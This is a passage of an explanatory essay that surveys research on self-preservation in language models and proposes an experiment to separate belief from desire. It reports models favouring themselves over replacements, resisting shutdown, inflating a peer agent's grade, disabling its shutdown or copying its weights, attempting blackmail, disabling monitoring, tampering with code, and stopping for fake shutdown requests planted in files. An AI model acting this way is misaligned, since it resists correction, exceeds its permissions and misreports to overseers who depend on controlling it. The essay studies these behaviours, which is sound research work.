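*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini et al., 2026) varies the belief about the target more cleanly, by keeping the facts the same and swapping the roles. It tested 23 models on 1,000 invented scenarios in which a company was considering a new AI system. The new system scored up to five percentage points better on average than the one in use. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the existing system and once as the proposed replacement, with the same scores both times.

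Their self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios in which a model recommended keeping the old system when it played the old one and switching when it played the new one. An agent that wanted only good software for the company would give the same answer in both roles. The rate was above 40% for most models, including 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for a fast, non-reasoning version of Grok 4, but it was only 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

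A model that chose each answer by tossing a coin would score 25%, because one in four pairs of answers would fit the pattern. It would produce the opposite pattern, voting against itself in both roles, just as often. Migliarini and colleagues found this opposite pattern extremely rare, so chance does not explain the high rates.

Advocacy might explain why the models reverse themselves, since a debater who argues for whichever side she draws does the same without caring which side wins. To check, Migliarini and colleagues asked models to compare the two systems as outsiders. Models playing the would-be replacement consistently agreed with the outsider's verdicts. When they played the existing system, the models with the highest rates agreed weakly or not at all. Most of the distortion therefore occurs in the role that faces replacement. This does not rule out advocacy, because the new system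 always had the better scores, so a model arguing for it was also arguing for what the evidence supported.

When the prompt described the new system as a fine-tuned version of the old one (the same model with some further training), the rate fell from 33.2% to 16.7% in the thinking version of Qwen3-30B, which writes out its reasoning first, and from 76.6% to 67.9% in the version that doesn't. Hao and Ho likewise found that a model approves different replacements depending on what it says "I" refers to. To an agent with an impersonal goal, the relation between the two systems would matter only as evidence of how well the new one would work.

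Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a low rate, but in a version of the experiment with real model names and published scores, it accepted nearly any challenger as its replacement, including some with lower scores. A model can therefore give the same answer in both roles either because it weighs the evidence or because it accepts whichever challenger it is offered.

Because the new system always takes over the work, the test can distinguish an impersonal goal from a personal goal or a final desire to survive, if we set advocacy aside. It can't distinguish the last two from each other, because the work never ends. Migliarini and colleagues say their rate measures preferences revealed under constraint, not the motives behind them.

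### Protecting another model

In the early 2026 study *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, researchers led by Dawn Song at Berkeley threatened to shut down a different model from the one being tested. They tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. In one scenario, the model had to grade another AI agent's work, and under company policy, a low score would lead to that agent's shutdown. Many models inflated the score, and some disabled the shutdown or copied the other agent's weights elsewhere. The paper reports rates of up to 99%, and Gizmodo gives 99.7% for Gemini 3 Flash disabling the shutdown of an agent it had a good relationship with. Song told Fortune (2026) that the prompt did not mention protecting the other agent.

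A model in this test has no reason to believe "I am the one who will be shut down", and protecting the other agent interferes with its assigned task, so neither its own survival nor completing the task is an obvious motive for doing so. That agent is also irrelevant to future work. The only connection between the two is a record of 47 rounds of trust games, which the researchers chose because the games had nothing to do with the task.

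But the two agents had names such as Gemini Agent 1 and Gemini Agent 2. If "I" refers to a file of weights or a shared persona, deleting the second agent might count as deleting oneself. A follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, instead pairs Gemini with agents called Claude, Llama or the invented "Alpha". Another control replaces the other agent's weights with a customer database. If a model saves the database as readily as the weights, it may just avoid deleting anything valuable.

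Another article, Fortune (2026), quotes the researchers' suggested explanations, which include patterns learned from human data and a general aversion to harming other agents. Whatever the cause, the result complicates every other test in this area, because a model that protects itself may be treating itself as it would treat any model under threat. Similarly, the basement robot protected unit 7 without knowing that it was itself unit 7.

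### Tests on newer models

Current Claude models blackmail much less often than the models tested in 2025. According to Chin, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that additional training had cut the rate in its test from 65% to 19%, and that its newer models score at or close to zero on the original scenario. The same report and a later update described other problems in tests of agents working on their own, such as secretly tampering with code.

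In *ShutdownMod* (2026), Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues including Thornley tested seven models, among them GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6. They inserted a request to stop at ten points in each of 150 recorded programming and command-line tasks, and worded it in six ways, for 63,000 tests across the seven models. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or first check the request's digital signature.

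Overall, models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (real developers' conversations). The highest rate for a single model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol, Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6 stayed at or below 1.1% on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and always complied on SWE-chat. These rates can't be compared directly with Palisade's because the tasks, requests and scoring differ.

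Trust in the shutdown message had a large effect on compliance. When Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, Fable 5's failures to comply on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23%, and Kimi K3's from 3.9% to 29.1%. They also hid fake shutdown requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes, and Fable 5 stopped for one. An agent that ignores an unsigned request may be guarding against an impostor, as its developers want. Suspicion was the most common stated reason for non-compliance on Terminal-Bench, accounting for 38.6% of failures.

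Other responses fit the coffee argument better. In 12% to 26% of failures, the model wrote that the task came first, and in another 14.4% of failures on SWE-bench, it wrote that the work was nearly finished. Kimi K3, for example, verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted its fix. On SWE-bench, the failure rate rose from 0.3% when the request came early in the recording to 1.2% when it came late. These are only the models' written explanations, and more than half of the SWE-bench failures had none.

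The message that the requesting team had cancelled the task produced the fewest failures in all three sets. An agent that resists shutdown in order to finish its task should fail least here, because it has nothing left to finish. But the message did not mention stopping the model, although complying meant choosing an action named TERMINATE. The models may not have expected to be shut down, in which case even a model with a desire to survive would comply. The test would be more informative if the cancellation message added "and staff will now shut down this instance".

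### Where the behaviour might come from

The best evidence for the task-completion explanation comes from experiments that add or remove a goal. In December 2024, Apollo Research strongly instructed OpenAI's o1 to pursue a goal and let it find messages about its coming replacement. Chin reports that o1 tried to disable its monitoring in about 5% of tests, and in less than 1% without the strong instruction. In *SchemeArena* (2026), adding an explicit long-term goal raised the rate of scheming (covertly pursuing an objective against overseers' wishes) to 74–81% in four models. Two of these models, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind the current generation, and scheming includes much more than avoiding shutdown. Task completion also doesn't easily explain why a model would sabotage its own assignment to save another agent.

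Training might instead have taught models to resist. Palisade's researchers suggested that rewarding models for correct answers in maths and coding also rewards them for getting around obstacles. A model trained this way could treat a shutdown as another obstacle without wanting to survive, even as a means to finishing its task. Training might also lead a model that valued survival only as a means to value it for its own sake, but a high rate of resistance would not show that this had happened.

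Some measures of resistance make it harder to tell what an agent wants. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) aims to study resistance that arises as a side effect of training, and bars 32 words and phrases, including "shutdown" and "survival". It counts both arguing to keep running and asking for a backup as resistance, and helping with a handover as acceptance. An agent that identified with its weights might want only the backup, and one that wanted only the work done would welcome the handover. Under a single score, the first would count as resisting and the second as accepting, but the score wouldn't show what either wanted.

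Role-play is another possible explanation. Language models learn from human writing, in which characters under threat usually try to survive, and a dramatic scenario may prompt a model to continue the story. The training that cut Claude's blackmail rate to 19% included fictional stories about well-behaved AI, which suggests that stories can influence this behaviour. It also included examples of AI safety principles, so the stories may account for only part of the drop. A model that reliably plays a character who wants to survive could do as much damage as one that really wants to. But if role-play is the explanation, when the model acts should depend more on cues in the story than on what would be gained or lost through shutdown.

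A model's belief that it is being tested can push the results either way. Anthropic found that Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real, so tests may understate the risk. But the DeepMind team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning questioned whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the runs where it failed to comply. A model that treats the task as a puzzle may get around a shutdown because it takes that to be the solution. In the role-swap study, adding "This is an evaluation" to the prompt lowered the rate for the thinking version of Qwen3-30B by 13.5 points but barely changed it for the other version.

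Realistic settings help but haven't settled the matter. Outside judges found the SWE-chat tests harder to recognise as tests than the SWE-bench ones. Qwen 3.8 27B and Kimi K3 failed more often on SWE-chat than on SWE-bench, while DeepSeek V4 Pro failed less often. If hiding the test simply exposed a suppressed urge to survive, we would expect failures to rise more uniformly across the models.

### A design that would separate belief from desire

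The role-swap test varies what the model believes about the target, Anthropic's variation supplies a successor, and the DeepMind team's last condition lets the model finish its task. Because these factors can interact, a decisive experiment would vary them independently.

Suppose ten instances of a language model each handle one coffee order. Each instance tested reads the same notice that an automatic process will stop process 7 at noon, and it can cancel the stop by accepting a slightly lower score. Before the notice, some instances read that they are process 7 and others that they are process 4. They also read whether another instance would reliably take over process 7's order and whether process 7 has already delivered it. The table shows when each desire gives an instance a reason to cancel the stop, where "I" refers to that instance.

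| Who will stop | Process 7's order | Takeover available | The orders arrive | I deliver my order | I keep running | No instance stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| This instance | Unfinished | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This instance | Unfinished | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| This instance | Finished | Either | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Another instance | Unfinished | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
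| Another instance | Unfinished | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Another instance | Finished | Either | No | No | No | Yes |

Each desire has a different column. The last column represents the concern for other models that the Berkeley results suggest, and without the rows about another instance it would match the column for a desire to survive. Since the notice, the order at risk and the means of cancelling the stop are the same in every version, a difference between the "process 7" and "process 4" versions must come from how the model interprets its own number. In separate runs, experimenters could ask the model which instance the notice concerns, to confirm that it had made the connection. They could also leave the number out, which would put the model in the basement robot's position.

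Real models will probably show a mixture, so the evidence would be how much the rate changes from row to row. With 1,000 runs for each of the eight combinations, the experiment would need 8,000 runs per model, slightly fewer than the 9,000 per model that Biyani and colleagues ran. The notice should carry a valid signature, and nobody should ask the model to allow the stop, since a model with a weak desire to survive could then allow it out of obedience.

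Experimenters could check for role-play by repeating the runs with a plain administrative notice and with a dramatic one. If the drama changed the rate more than the takeover or the finished order did, the model would be responding mainly to the story. Experimenters could also place the same notices in recordings of ordinary work, and compare runs in which the model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. This would help show how much of the remaining pattern depends on the model suspecting that the situation isn't real.
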